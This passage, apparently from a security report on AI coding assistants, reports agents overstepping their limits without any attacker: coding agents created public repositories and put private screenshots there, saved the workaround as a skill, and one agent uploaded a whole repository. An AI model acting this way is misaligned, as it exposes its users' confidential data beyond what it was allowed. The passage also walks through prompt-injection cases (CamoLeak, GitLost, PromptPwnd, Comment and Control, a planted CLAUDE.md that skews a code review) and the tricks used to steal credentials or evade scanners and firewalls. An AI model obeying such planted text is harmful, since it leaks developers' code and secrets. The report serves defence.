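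Turning off images, as GitHub did, avoids that problem but leaves links as a possible route for leaks. Before he found the Camo method, Mayraz had a version of CamoLeak in which the user clicked a link with the private data in its address, and Legit Security mentions no change to links in GitHub's fix. Willison writes in *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* that GitLab's change does cover links. A leak that needs a click is less dangerous than one that doesn't, but developers often click links in answers.

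A fix in one product does not protect the others. Embrace The Red's *Cline* describes the image leak in Cline, which read a file of secrets on the developer's machine and then displayed the image automatically. The security company VerSprite found the same flaw in two more editor extensions, Continue and CodeGPT. Its *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue* reports that Continue's makers fixed it, but *Another Day, Another Leak* reports that CodeGPT's maker took no action.

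Sometimes the vendor does not consider the injection something it needs to fix. In July 2025, Tenable, another security company, told GitHub that a file's name could steer Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that the vendor will not fix this because it expects the editor's Workspace Trust feature to deal with it. That feature asks developers whether they trust a project's authors. Relying on it is reasonable for a folder downloaded from a stranger, but less so for a trusted project that accepts files from outside contributors. Tenable's attack required the victim to approve some actions.

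The fixes made the assistants only slightly less useful, which is probably why vendors chose them. Copilot Chat can no longer show a diagram from the developer's own README or a screenshot from a bug report, so the developer has to open the page to see it. Duo can still show pictures hosted on GitLab, but not those hosted elsewhere. Removing access to private code would have protected far better against theft, but the assistants could then no longer answer questions about the code their users work on.

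Duo has changed a lot since 2025. According to GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems*, the current web chat still has the user's access and can also write to public and private projects. GitLab states that without strict limits on tools "the full trifecta is present", and it relies mainly on the user to approve each write. It also scans for prompt injection, but the default setting on GitLab.com only logs detections without blocking them. The 2025 attack no longer works, but a user who approves the wrong comment could now publish the same private code.

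### Bad advice

An answer can also do harm without contacting any outside server. Legit Security's researchers got Duo to include a malicious JavaScript package in the code it recommended, present a dangerous link as safe, and tell reviewers that a malicious merge request was safe to accept. Mayraz later got Copilot Chat to suggest a malicious package to a user other than the one who had posted the hidden comment.

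If an attacker gets the assistant to recommend a malicious package, no private code leaves in the answer itself. But a developer who installs the package runs the attacker's code with the developer's own access, and that code can steal files without further help from the model. False reassurance about a malicious change may be harder to notice, because a reviewer who asks the assistant for a second opinion gets one influenced by whoever wrote the change.

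Sources disagree about GitLab's position on the injection. Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* reports that GitLab fixed the HTML problem but did not regard the remaining injection as a security issue, because it doesn't directly lead to unauthorized access or code execution. Legit Security writes that GitLab acknowledged the injection as a security issue and confirmed that it had fixed both problems. The only change Legit Security describes in detail is to how answers are displayed, which would not stop the assistant from giving bad advice.

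GitLab's argument, as Techzine reports it, is correct in a narrow sense, because a person still has to accept the code. But people use an assistant for review partly so they can read less closely. GitLab now tells users that its guardrails, which include marking off untrusted text for the model, "do not eliminate all vulnerabilities".

The researchers tested Duo in early 2025. Newer models are harder to steer, so today's Duo may ignore the text that worked then. But this harm doesn't depend on an exfiltration channel that could be closed, so any protection has to come from the model or from a person who reads the code.

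### Leaks without an attacker

Some private material leaks without any hostile text, because an agent with broad permissions mistakenly puts it in the wrong place. In September 2026, *PixelLeak*, from the security company Glow, reported more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages, spread over more than 900 repositories and originating from developers at over 300 organizations. Glow says these organizations include a frontier AI lab and one of the world's largest technology companies.

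In each case Glow investigated, a developer had asked an agent to show that a visual change worked, usually with before-and-after screenshots for reviewers. GitHub let people attach images to a pull request in the browser, but not through its command-line program, which the agents used. The agents put the images in public repositories instead.

Glow reproduced this with Claude Code running Opus 5. The developer asked for a new header color in a Minesweeper game in a private repository. The agent's recorded reasoning was that GitHub's image proxy fetches pictures without logging in, so pictures from a private repository would appear broken to the reviewers. The agent was also trying to keep the screenshots out of the project's own files, so it created a new public repository for them, where anyone could see them.

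Besides unreleased buttons and menus, the images showed company records and internal tools. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent published screenshots of a billing screen showing a utility company's records. At a financial firm, the images and recordings showed an internal console for moving money. About a third of the affected organizations had developers who used gitshot, an open-source program that puts screenshots online for reviewers to see. In several large companies, the agent had discovered gitshot by itself.

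Agents can also repeatedly use such a workaround. At one software vendor, agents began publishing screenshots in early July, and within a week more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill to use on every task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with descriptions of features still weeks or months from release.

Companies had trouble noticing these leaks. In 93% of cases the images were in an employee's personal account, which a check of the company's own repositories would miss. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, explains that the manufacturer's security team missed its leak because the agent ran on an employee's laptop, outside the company's GitHub organization. The images were still online when Glow got in touch. Scanners for leaked passwords usually read text, so they would miss a password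 in a screenshot.

Glow sells security products, and its count is hard to check. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026), the company has not explained how it found or counted the images, or said whether outsiders downloaded any. The laboratory test makes the basic story believable but doesn't show how often agents do this.

Defences against prompt injection would not have helped, because nobody was trying to steer the agents. Willison's test would not have flagged these set-ups either if the agents had read only the company's own text. A token without permission to create public repositories would have blocked this particular workaround.

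GitHub has removed the original reason for the workaround. Mynavi News reports that on 1 September GitHub added image attachments to its command-line program, and coding agents can use them too. The feature requires write access to the repository and doesn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines. Unlike the Duo and Copilot fixes, which removed a feature, this one added the feature that the agents lacked. Agents that still load a saved skill for the old method may keep using that method until somebody deletes the skill.

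People who build software with AI can also publish it by mistake. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Employees without security training made many of them and published internal tools without basic access controls.

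Code can also go to the assistant's maker. The security company Penligent describes a test in which version 0.2.93 of Grok Build, a coding agent, uploaded a complete repository, including files that the model didn't need for its task. Checking every source for hostile instructions would not have prevented this. After the finding became public, the researcher tested the same version again and saw that the server was now sending the agent an instruction not to upload. Penligent points out that this doesn't confirm that the maker deleted the code it had already received.

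## Whose permissions the assistant uses, and how far they reach

After the fixes for the image leaks, Duo and Copilot Chat still had the permissions of whoever was asking. An organization can instead give an assistant its own account, or a token for one or all of the organization's repositories. That choice limits how much a successful prompt injection can expose.

### One injection, four arrangements

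Suppose an organization has one public repository and 40 private ones. A developer can read 12 of the private ones, and the organization has assigned its coding agent to three of those 12. A stranger hides an instruction in an issue on the public repository. The developer asks the agent about the issue, and the model follows the instruction. The number of private repositories the stranger can then reach depends on whose permissions the agent uses:

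| What the agent uses | Private repositories exposed |
|---|---|
| The developer's own access | Up to 12 |
| A token for the whole organization | Up to 40 |
| A token for the public repository only | 0 |
| Its own identity, limited to what both it and the developer may open | Up to 3 |

These are upper limits, because the stranger still needs a way to send the data out and has to get the model to open each repository. They also don't account for what the repositories contain, and the agent's three could include the payment system.

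With borrowed access, what an injection can expose depends on who asks. If an administrator who can read all 40 private repositories had asked the same question, the injection could have exposed all 40. The issue also stays open after the first developer has read it. Each time a colleague asks an assistant about it, the assistant uses that colleague's permissions, so over a few weeks the stranger could collect files from every repository that any of them can read. If the agent has its own identity and the organization has assigned it to three repositories, the stranger can collect files from only those three, however many people ask.

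When an agent has a separate token for each repository, an injection through a public repository doesn't give the attacker access to any private ones. If the agent later works on a private repository, hostile text in a library's README could give the attacker access to that repository alone.

### What GitHub's tokens cover

GitHub Actions provides a built-in token, GITHUB_TOKEN, for its automated jobs. According to GitHub, the token cannot access other repositories and suits simple workflows that only comment on or label things in their own repository. A team that gives its agent only this token gets the zero in the table without extra work.

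An agent that has to read other private repositories needs another credential, such as a personal access token. The owner of an older "classic" token cannot limit it to particular repositories. With the newer fine-grained kind, the owner selects specific repositories or all of them, and GitHub has separate read permissions for file contents, issues and pull requests. A fine-grained token can therefore be very narrow, but an administrator who selects "All repositories" may create one that covers the whole organization.

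The other option is a GitHub App, which an organization's administrator installs and which has an identity separate from any employee's. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends apps for work across repositories because their tokens rotate automatically and allow finer control over access. An app's permissions also don't grow when an employee is promoted. However, an app acting under its own identity has the same access no matter who uses it. If it covers three repositories and a developer can read only one of them, that developer could use the agent to read the other two.

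### Borrowed access: the GitHub MCP server

Willison's example of the lethal trifecta was GitHub's MCP server, and Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack through it. Invariant Labs set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories, then posted a hostile issue in the public one. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the game's open issues.

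The model read the hostile issue, opened the private repositories, and put what it found into a pull request in the game's public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request named a private project and revealed the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user might have stopped this. But many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, according to Invariant Labs. The result is also for a May 2025 model, and newer models might refuse the same issue.

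Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. The user's credentials covered both the public game repository and the private repositories, so every request the agent made was valid.

The researchers recommend giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. They find ordinary token permissions too rigid, so they also propose a rule that checks the agent's tool calls and allows only one repository per session. In the example above, the developer's token would still cover 12 private repositories, but a session that began with the public repository could not reach any of them. The developer would not have to change tokens between tasks.

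Invariant Labs, whose own product enforces such rules, says that limiting an agent to one repository maintains full functionality within authorized boundaries, but this is true only of tasks that fit inside one repository. The agent could not, for example, compare a public library with the private product that uses it. The rule also doesn't reduce the token's permissions, so someone who stole the token could use all of its access.

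### Organization-wide access: GitLost

A token that covers the whole organization is riskier when the agent can run without a developer prompting it. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a team describe a job in plain English and runs it with a coding agent inside GitHub Actions. Typical uses include issue sorting, failed-test analysis and documentation (GitHub, 2026). GitHub released Agentic Workflows in February 2026 and moved it to public preview in June.

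Levi, who leads research at Noma Security, described the company's attack on it in *GitLost* on 6 July. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and body and could post a comment in reply. It also had read access to the organization's other repositories, public and private.

The researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. After an automation assigned it, the agent fetched a README from a private repository and posted it as a public comment. GitHub's model-level guardrails did not stop this. The agent could run on Claude or GitHub Copilot, and Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Copilot handled the request.

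Noma ran the test on its own repositories, and only one private README leaked, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). The same read access would presumably have covered source code too. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi blames a mismatch between the agent's permissions, which covered the whole organization, and its inputs, which came from a public page.

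#### Product flaw or customer mistake?

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Expert Insights calls the agent "misconfigured" and attributes the leak to excessive permissions combined with a failed guardrail. Parts of GitHub's documentation support each view.

GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* (June 2026 version) explains that by default the agent's GitHub tools can read the current repository and all public ones. To let them read other private repositories, the team must add a personal token or a GitHub App. This theft would not have been possible against a team that kept the defaults, so whoever set up the workflow is responsible for the extra access.

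However, the same page describes a setting that restricts which repositories the tools can open, and its default is "all", meaning everything the token covers. A team might add a token because its agent needs one private library. If the token is too broad and the team doesn't know to change the setting, the agent could read every private repository while taking requests from strangers. GitHub could have made the default safer by requiring the team to name the repositories.

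GitHub also had a protection that might have kept the issue away from the model. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) reports that a March release replaced an automatic "lockdown" with a filter on public repositories that requires content to have at least "approved" status. A collaborator's review comment has that status, according to *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next.

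Levi's list of the workflow's settings doesn't mention the filter. The filter may have been off, or the issue text may have reached the model by a route that the filter didn't cover. Noma may also have opened the issue from an account with trusted status in its own repository, and the filter would then have let the text through. In that case, the same issue from a stranger might have failed.

GitHub has said little in this debate. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that GitHub knew Noma planned to publish but did not respond to The Register, and that it had not added Noma's proposed documentation warning about sharing keys between repositories. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* reports that GitHub later updated its documentation and that Noma believes the design flaw remains. Kiteworks, which sells controls for AI agents, doesn't explain what GitHub changed.

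The customer in this test granted the access, and the product's defaults did not narrow it. Both mistakes are easy to make because, as Kiteworks points out, setting up broad access once takes less work than fitting it to each task. The issue now affects more teams, since GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on its Free, Team and Enterprise plans on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). Whether a workflow could repeat the GitLost leak still depends largely on the token its team adds.

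GitHub Next also describes a rule that could limit the damage from a broad token. The system labels data by secrecy, and an agent that has read private data can write only to places labeled at least as secret. If this rule had applied to Noma's comment, the agent could have read the private README but not posted it on the public issue.

### One repository: RoguePilot

An attacker can do serious damage even with a token for a single repository. In RoguePilot, the February 2026 attack, such a token leaked from a codespace. Orca Security explains that GitHub generates this token automatically and usually limits it to the repository in use, but gives it both read and write access.

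In the worked example, such a token for the public repository would not expose any private repositories. But Orca describes the outcome as a full repository takeover, because the token's write access would let an attacker change the code. For a public library, that could be worse than a leak, since people who install it could run the attacker's changes.

RoguePilot also differs from the MCP server case and GitLost in that the attacker obtained the token itself. An attacker who only steers an agent is limited by a model that may refuse and a harness that restricts its tools. Someone with the token can avoid both by sending requests directly to GitHub from another computer until the token stops working.

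The harness was supposed to keep Copilot's file tools inside the project's folder, but a gap in that limit let Copilot read a copy of the token stored elsewhere on the machine. Orca advises vendors to stop feeding issue text to agents automatically and to give tokens narrower permissions and shorter lifetimes.

### Requiring permission from both: GitLab's composite identity

Hardy's compiler could use either its own authority or its caller's. GitLab's composite identity instead requires the permissions of both the user who made the request and a service account, which is a platform account for software. A single token identifies both. According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, an agent can open a project only if the user has access to it and the service account is a member of it.

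GitLab also limits the agent to the more restrictive of two roles, the user's and the service account's. The service account has the Developer role, so the agent gets only a Developer's powers even when a Maintainer, who has broader powers over a project, starts it. An attacker can still confuse the agent, but the agent can act only in projects where both the user and the service account are allowed to act.

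In the worked example, that means three private repositories, but the number can grow without anyone changing the agent's task. When an organization enables one of its own flows (GitLab's term for automated tasks) for a project, GitLab adds that flow's service account to the project. When a user later runs the flow in one project, it can reach every other project that both the user and the service account can access, even if the user has never run it there.

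GitLab's built-in flows work similarly, using service accounts that belong to every project where the organization has turned those flows on. If it turned them on for all 40 private repositories, the developer's agent could reach the same 12 as the developer, and an administrator's agent could reach all 40. The protection therefore depends on limiting how many projects the service accounts belong to. Giving different flows different accounts helps, because an agent that writes tests then doesn't get access to the projects of one that fixes security bugs.

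Composite identity also has two exceptions. It doesn't cover Duo Agentic Chat, in the web interface or in editors, so the chat panel still uses the user's access, which made the 2025 Duo attack possible. Scheduled automations also run without it, because no user starts them. Only the service account's role limits their access, so in the example all three repositories stay exposed even if no employee can read all three.

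After an attack, the organization needs to find out what the agent opened. If the agent used the developer's own token, its requests can look like the developer's. A composite token records both the service account and the user. But the log of requests made with these tokens covers only one of GitLab's interfaces and leaves out Git operations such as copying a whole repository. Investigators therefore also have to check the logs of the jobs the agent ran.

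### Keeping the credential from the agent

Whichever identity the agent uses, someone has to decide how long its token lasts and where to store it. *GitHub App Authentication for the GitHub Agent* (Aradhyula, 2026) describes replacing personal tokens, which needed monthly rotation, with GitHub App tokens that expire after 60 minutes and refresh automatically. A token stolen at a random moment would remain valid for about two weeks on average with monthly rotation, compared with half an hour with the 60-minute expiry. GitLab also set a one-hour limit in an implementation note for composite identity.

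A short token lifetime helps much less when the attacker steers the agent instead of stealing the token. The agent in GitLost needed the credential only long enough to read a file, and with automatic refreshing, an agent always has a valid token when the hostile text arrives. A thief who keeps access to the machine can also wait for the next token.

Narrow scope limits both kinds of attack, but it can stop legitimate work. In *Gitlab with repositoryDependencies*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reports a failed build pipeline. Cursor's cloud agents push code to GitLab with a token for a single project, but this pipeline also needed configuration from another project. The agent had copies of the other repositories, but the identity that ran the pipeline had access to only one. The user asked for a service account covering several projects and was told that Cursor didn't support this on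 gitlab.com.

Another way to guard against token theft is a credential proxy, a separate program that adds the real token to the agent's requests and passes them on to GitHub. The agent holds no token, or only a stand-in that is useless elsewhere, so hostile text cannot get it to reveal the real one.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists configuration files, login keys, information about running programs, and workflow logs as places on an ordinary machine where an agent with shell access might find secrets. GitHub therefore runs the agent for Agentic Workflows in its own isolated container with restricted internet access. A separate gateway starts the MCP servers and handles the agent's requests to them, and another proxy handles calls to the language model.

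If the codespace in RoguePilot had kept its token behind such a proxy, Copilot would have had no usable credential to leak. The same precaution would protect tokens in build pipelines, where the attackers in GitInject got agents to publish them.

A proxy cannot determine why the agent made a request. If the token covers a private repository and the model follows a stranger's instruction to open it, the proxy adds the credential and returns the file, just as it would for the developer. *GitLost*, published by mcp.directory, a small site about MCP tools, identifies an MCP server as the component that leaked the private file. If GitHub's gateway was in place, as GitHub's March description implies, the gateway could have kept the token safe and still returned the README.

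A proxy also does not close every exfiltration channel, because GitHub itself can be one. Haulos recommends stand-in credentials in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* but warns about this gap. An agent that needs GitHub for its work can post private text in a public comment there, and a firewall that allows GitHub will let the comment through. Haulos also notes that an app's token can still reach all public repositories, including any that an attacker controls.

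A proxy can also limit the agent's access if its operator gives it rules, such as an allowlist of repositories or a ban on writing. These rules work much like a narrower token, and somebody has to choose them just as carefully. Without them, a proxy in front of the organization-wide token in the worked example would keep the stranger from getting the token but still let the agent reach all 40 private repositories.

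## Assistants that run automatically in build pipelines

In GitLost, the agent's job started when an automation assigned the stranger's issue, without anyone asking the agent a question. Many projects now run assistants this way in their build pipelines, the automated jobs that a platform runs when code or discussion changes. Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 report from the company Aikido Security, describes maintainers who face a growing number of issues and pull requests and have assistants label them, summarize long threads and answer users. In September 2026, a GitHub code search by Isbarov and colleagues returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's ready-made pipeline step for Claude Code, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI.

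### What changes when an event starts the assistant

A stranger who hides an instruction in a pull request normally has to wait for a developer to ask an assistant about it. In a pipeline, the stranger can trigger the assistant by opening an issue. The assistant often replies in a public comment, and the session log may go unread unless something goes wrong.

The job also has its own credentials. GitHub supplies a GITHUB_TOKEN, and the workflow's author normally adds a key for the model provider, which the harness needs to call the model. Some jobs hold cloud credentials as well. If the agent can run shell commands, it may be able to access all of these. A thief could run up the owner's bill with the model key, or change the project with a token that has write access.

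GitHub's standard step for copying a repository onto the job's machine saves the token in the copy's settings, where few owners would look, and some of the attacks in GitInject depended on that. Isbarov and colleagues tried 69 attacks on a live pipeline and compared the results with the verdicts of three simulated test environments. Fourteen attacks worked on the live pipeline. The best simulator, AgentDojo, rated ten of them as safe, and the other two missed all fourteen. A simulated shell returns nothing where the real machine returns a working credential. The simulators were not designed for pipelines, but a team that tested its agent only in one of them could easily mistake an unsafe agent for a safe one.

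By default, the Claude Code and Codex steps run only when the person who triggers them can write to the repository, but each has a setting that lets anyone trigger it. Daelman found that with Claude Code's setting changed, an attacker could almost always extract a privileged token, even when the workflow didn't paste the attacker's text into the prompt and Claude fetched it with its own tools. Codex has a second protection, which removes administrator rights on the machine, so an owner would have to weaken two settings to create a similar risk. Owners of public projects have a reason to let anyone trigger the assistant, because most people who file issues are outsiders and it couldn't otherwise sort their bug reports.

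### GitHub's two pull request triggers

Each workflow file names the event that starts it, called the trigger. GitHub has two main triggers for pull requests, and GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains how they treat a request from an outsider's fork:

| | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow file that runs | The version in the pull request, which the outsider can edit | The project's own version |
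| Built-in token | Read-only | Can write |
| Other secrets | Withheld | Available |

With the first trigger, the outsider may have rewritten the job, so GitHub gives the job almost nothing to steal. The second trigger gives the job substantial permissions, which it needs for tasks such as labeling outsiders' requests, and it is safe by default because none of the outsider's code runs. It becomes dangerous when the workflow's author makes the job fetch the outsider's version of the code and run its tests, because the outsider controls those tests and they run with the project's secrets. GitHub blames this mistake, known as a "pwn request", for several supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches many victims through software they all install. Jobs that start from a comment can also have access to secrets, and authors can make the same mistake with them.

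The usual rule is therefore not to run untrusted code with privileges. GitHub's guidance still lets a privileged job inspect an outsider's code, as long as it treats the code only as data. This can be unsafe when the job uses an AI agent to review the code, because plain-language instructions in the text it reads can steer the agent. The agent has the job's privileges, so it could publish a token even if the workflow never runs the outsider's code.

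Isbarov and colleagues conclude that even the safer trigger gives less protection once an agent is involved, because hostile text can still skew a review or expose the job's own token. That token is read-only when the request comes from an outsider, so stealing it on a public project would gain an attacker little. The safer trigger did protect other secrets, and the researchers needed `pull_request_target` to steal Google's model key.

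The safer trigger withholds secrets, including the model key, so an agent started by an outsider's pull request would normally have no model to call. Isbarov and colleagues call `pull_request_target` the natural choice for a project that wants every outside contribution reviewed automatically.

GitHub has tightened these rules several times. Since December 2025, the privileged trigger has always taken the workflow file from the default branch, which stops attackers from using outdated copies elsewhere in the repository. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* announced this a month earlier. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of the copying step that stops with an error when a privileged job tries to copy a fork's code in the common ways. This check doesn't cover jobs triggered by comments, or code that the job downloads by other means.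 GitHub (2026) also added policy settings that let an organization decide which people and events can start workflows.

GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced the last and largest change. From that date, a month later than first planned, GitHub will block the trigger in public repositories unless the owner's policy allows it. Private repositories keep the old behavior. The block should help with agents as well as ordinary jobs, since an outsider's pull request will start fewer privileged jobs of any kind. It doesn't affect jobs started by issues, and the attackers in the next three cases could all get in through an issue.

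### PromptPwnd

Daelman described a pattern in workflows built on Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Codex and AI Inference, a GitHub feature for calling a model from a job. The workflow put a stranger's text into the prompt of an agent that held a privileged token and had a tool that could write to the project. He also found the pattern in GitLab pipelines.

Daelman's detailed example was Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, where an agent sorted new issues. The job held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could write to issues and pull requests. Google had not given the agent a general shell, and allowed it only four commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. The workflow also passed the issue's text through environment variables, the standard way to stop a shell from running part of the text as a command. That protected the shell, but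 the model still read the text. Daelman's issue got the agent to edit the issue's public description to include the Gemini key and the GitHub token.

Daelman ran this in a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so no real Google secret leaked. Google fixed its workflow within four days. Daelman reports no severity score from Google. The flaws in other projects were mostly in their owners' settings, so no single patch could fix them all.

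Aikido, which sells a scanner for this pattern, says that at least five Fortune 500 companies had it, but names none of them. Daelman also says that only some of these workflows had a confirmed attack path, and that some required the attacker to already be a collaborator.

### The Cline release

Seventeen days after Aikido published its warning about such workflows, Cline added one that had Claude analyze every incoming issue. Its settings let any GitHub user start the agent, which could run shell commands. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account.

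The token could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not push code. However, the issue workflow shared a cache with the nightly job that published new versions of Cline and held the publishing credentials. GitHub uses this cache to keep downloaded files between jobs so that later jobs run faster. An attacker who steered the agent could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the legitimate files, then leave altered ones under the names the nightly job expected. The nightly job would load them and run the attacker's code with access to the credentials.

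Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act on the report until he published it on 9 February. It then removed the workflow within half an hour and started replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers install packages. The management page that staff checked didn't show the exposed token, so it listed no active tokens.

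On 17 February somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate, legitimate open-source project, without asking the user. The rest of the package matched the previous release. Cline published a clean version and revoked the token about eight hours later.

The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The article also reports that Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Some of the downloads were probably automated, so the number of affected people is uncertain. Cline's extensions for code editors were not involved, and the company found no theft of user data.

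Rizwan describes the cache route as one an attacker could use, and the post-mortem doesn't establish who took the token or when. According to the post-mortem, Khan found signs of compromise in the nightly jobs, which fits that route. The harm was low by luck, because whoever held the token could have published anything under Cline's name.

Cline removed its AI issue workflows and decided that any replacement would be read-only and have no shell. It stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and it replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular job. Rizwan compares the old set-up to "giving every GitHub user shell access". In June, GitHub closed the cache route more generally (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). Jobs that an outsider can trigger can now read the default branch's cache but can't write to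 it, unless the owner opts out.

### Comment and Control

Two months after the Cline release, the security engineer Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University published an attack on three vendors' products. In Comment and Control, GitHub carries both the instruction and the stolen credentials, so the attacker doesn't need a server. The results come from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*:

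| Product | Where the hostile text was | What leaked | Vendor's rating | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Anthropic key and GitHub token | Critical, 9.4 out of 10 | Blocked one command |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Gemini key | No score reported | Added warnings to the model's instructions |
| GitHub Copilot agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Four credentials, including a GitHub token | Known architectural limitation | None reported at the time |

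The first two attacks needed no action from the victim. In the third, somebody at the project had to assign the issue to Copilot.

Copilot was the best defended of the three. GitHub removed sensitive values from the environment of any command the agent ran, scanned for secrets and put the agent behind a network firewall. Guan got past all three defenses. The program that launched the commands still held the values, and a command could read them from it. The agent then disguised the credentials so that the scanner missed them and sent them to GitHub in an ordinary push, which the firewall had to allow because pushing code is the agent's job.

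GitHub first called this a "previously identified architectural limitation", but later reopened the report and paid Guan $500. According to Techzine, GitHub had published a plan in March for more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall on outgoing traffic from Actions. GitHub's description was accurate, since the weakness comes from the agent processing strangers' text on the same machine that holds the secrets, but owners who assigned an issue to Copilot were still exposed.

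Guan considered the other fixes weak. Google added warnings but left the Gemini agent with the same tools. Anthropic blocked one command and left the rest available, although a security reviewer needs only a few commands. Guan expected a modified attack to work on Claude but did not test a full one.

### Novee Security's findings

Attacks on a related Anthropic product soon gave that prediction some support. Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex, running with default settings in the vendors' own repositories, and presented the full attacks at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. He found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub step, each after Anthropic had patched the one before (Witts, 2026, *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*).

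The first route got past 23 checks on shell commands. The checks treated one option as harmless text, but the program that received it interpreted it as the name of another program to run. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that this exposed GitHub and Anthropic credentials. After Anthropic removed shell access, Meged extracted secrets through read commands that needed no approval. His last route used Hugging Face's public download counters. Claude Code's web tool had that entire site approved in advance, including pages that any user can create, so the agent could leak a secret through its choice of what to request. CamoLeak had used the same idea with GitHub's image proxy. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* lists versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163 as affected.

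In Gemini CLI, Meged read secrets from the program that had launched the agent's command. Guan had used the same weakness against Copilot, and Isbarov and colleagues had used it against Gemini. Google rated the finding 10 out of 10 and changed which files and folders Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended, even though this broke existing set-ups. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* describes another part of the problem, a settings file in the repository that could run commands before the sandbox started. It lists 0.39.1 as the first unaffected version of Gemini CLI.

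The Codex attack targeted an OpenAI workflow that looked for duplicate issues in two passes, both working in the same folder. An instruction in a stranger's issue got the first pass to write an AGENTS.md file, and the second pass, which had more privileges, loaded that file as trusted guidance. Refusing instruction files from outsiders' pull requests would not have stopped this, because the project's own agent wrote the file. OpenAI split the passes into isolated jobs and now documents AGENTS.md as untrusted input. Underhill gives no severity score for the Codex or Claude Code flaws.

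Unlike in GitLost, the vendors could not blame a customer's settings. According to Witts, all the flaws Meged reported now have patches, and PointGuard AI reports no confirmed widespread exploitation. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. That is a small number compared with the 30,000 workflow files that mention Claude Code, although Novee's search may not have been exhaustive. The owner of a project with a two-pass workflow like OpenAI's may have to redesign the workflow as well as update the agent.

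### A reviewer that overlooks the flaw

An attacker can also manipulate a pipeline assistant's review without stealing anything. Legit Security, for example, got Duo to call a malicious merge request safe.

Isbarov and colleagues tested this with a pull request that added protection against forged requests, in which a hostile website makes a visitor's browser act on another site where the visitor is logged in. The new code checked the token sent by the browser against a secret one, and the planted weakness was that it used an ordinary comparison. An ordinary comparison stops at the first character that differs, so a guess that starts correctly takes slightly longer to reject, and an attacker who measures many responses may be able to work out the token. The code also included a false comment saying that it used the safe method, which takes the same time for every guess.

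The same pull request added a CLAUDE.md file with instructions for the reviewer to leave such comparisons alone because a separate security team handled them. Claude wrote in its review that the token comparison was in order and raised only points unrelated to security. When the researchers ran the same review without the file, Claude flagged the weakness.

The agent needed no shell, leaked no credentials, and stayed within its permissions. The researchers describe the result as "a finding the reviewer failed to make rather than an action it took". A log of the agent's actions would therefore look normal, and secret scanners would find nothing. The only visible sign is the CLAUDE.md file in the list of changes, which a careful maintainer might question but a hurried one could easily mistake for routine maintenance.

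The attack is only a first step, because the maintainer still has to accept the change, and the attacker then has to exploit a fairly subtle flaw on a live site. Its success also depends on the model, and Claude Opus 4.7 resisted it. But if a project automatically accepts changes after a clean review, no maintainer would have a chance to notice the flaw first.

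## Sandboxes and network limits

The pipeline attacks targeted temporary machines that hold a few credentials for one job. A developer's own computer usually holds far more, such as copies of several private repositories, keys for servers and cloud accounts, and the settings of the developer's tools. Unless restricted, an agent that runs commands there has the same access as the developer.

### An attack without malicious code in the repository

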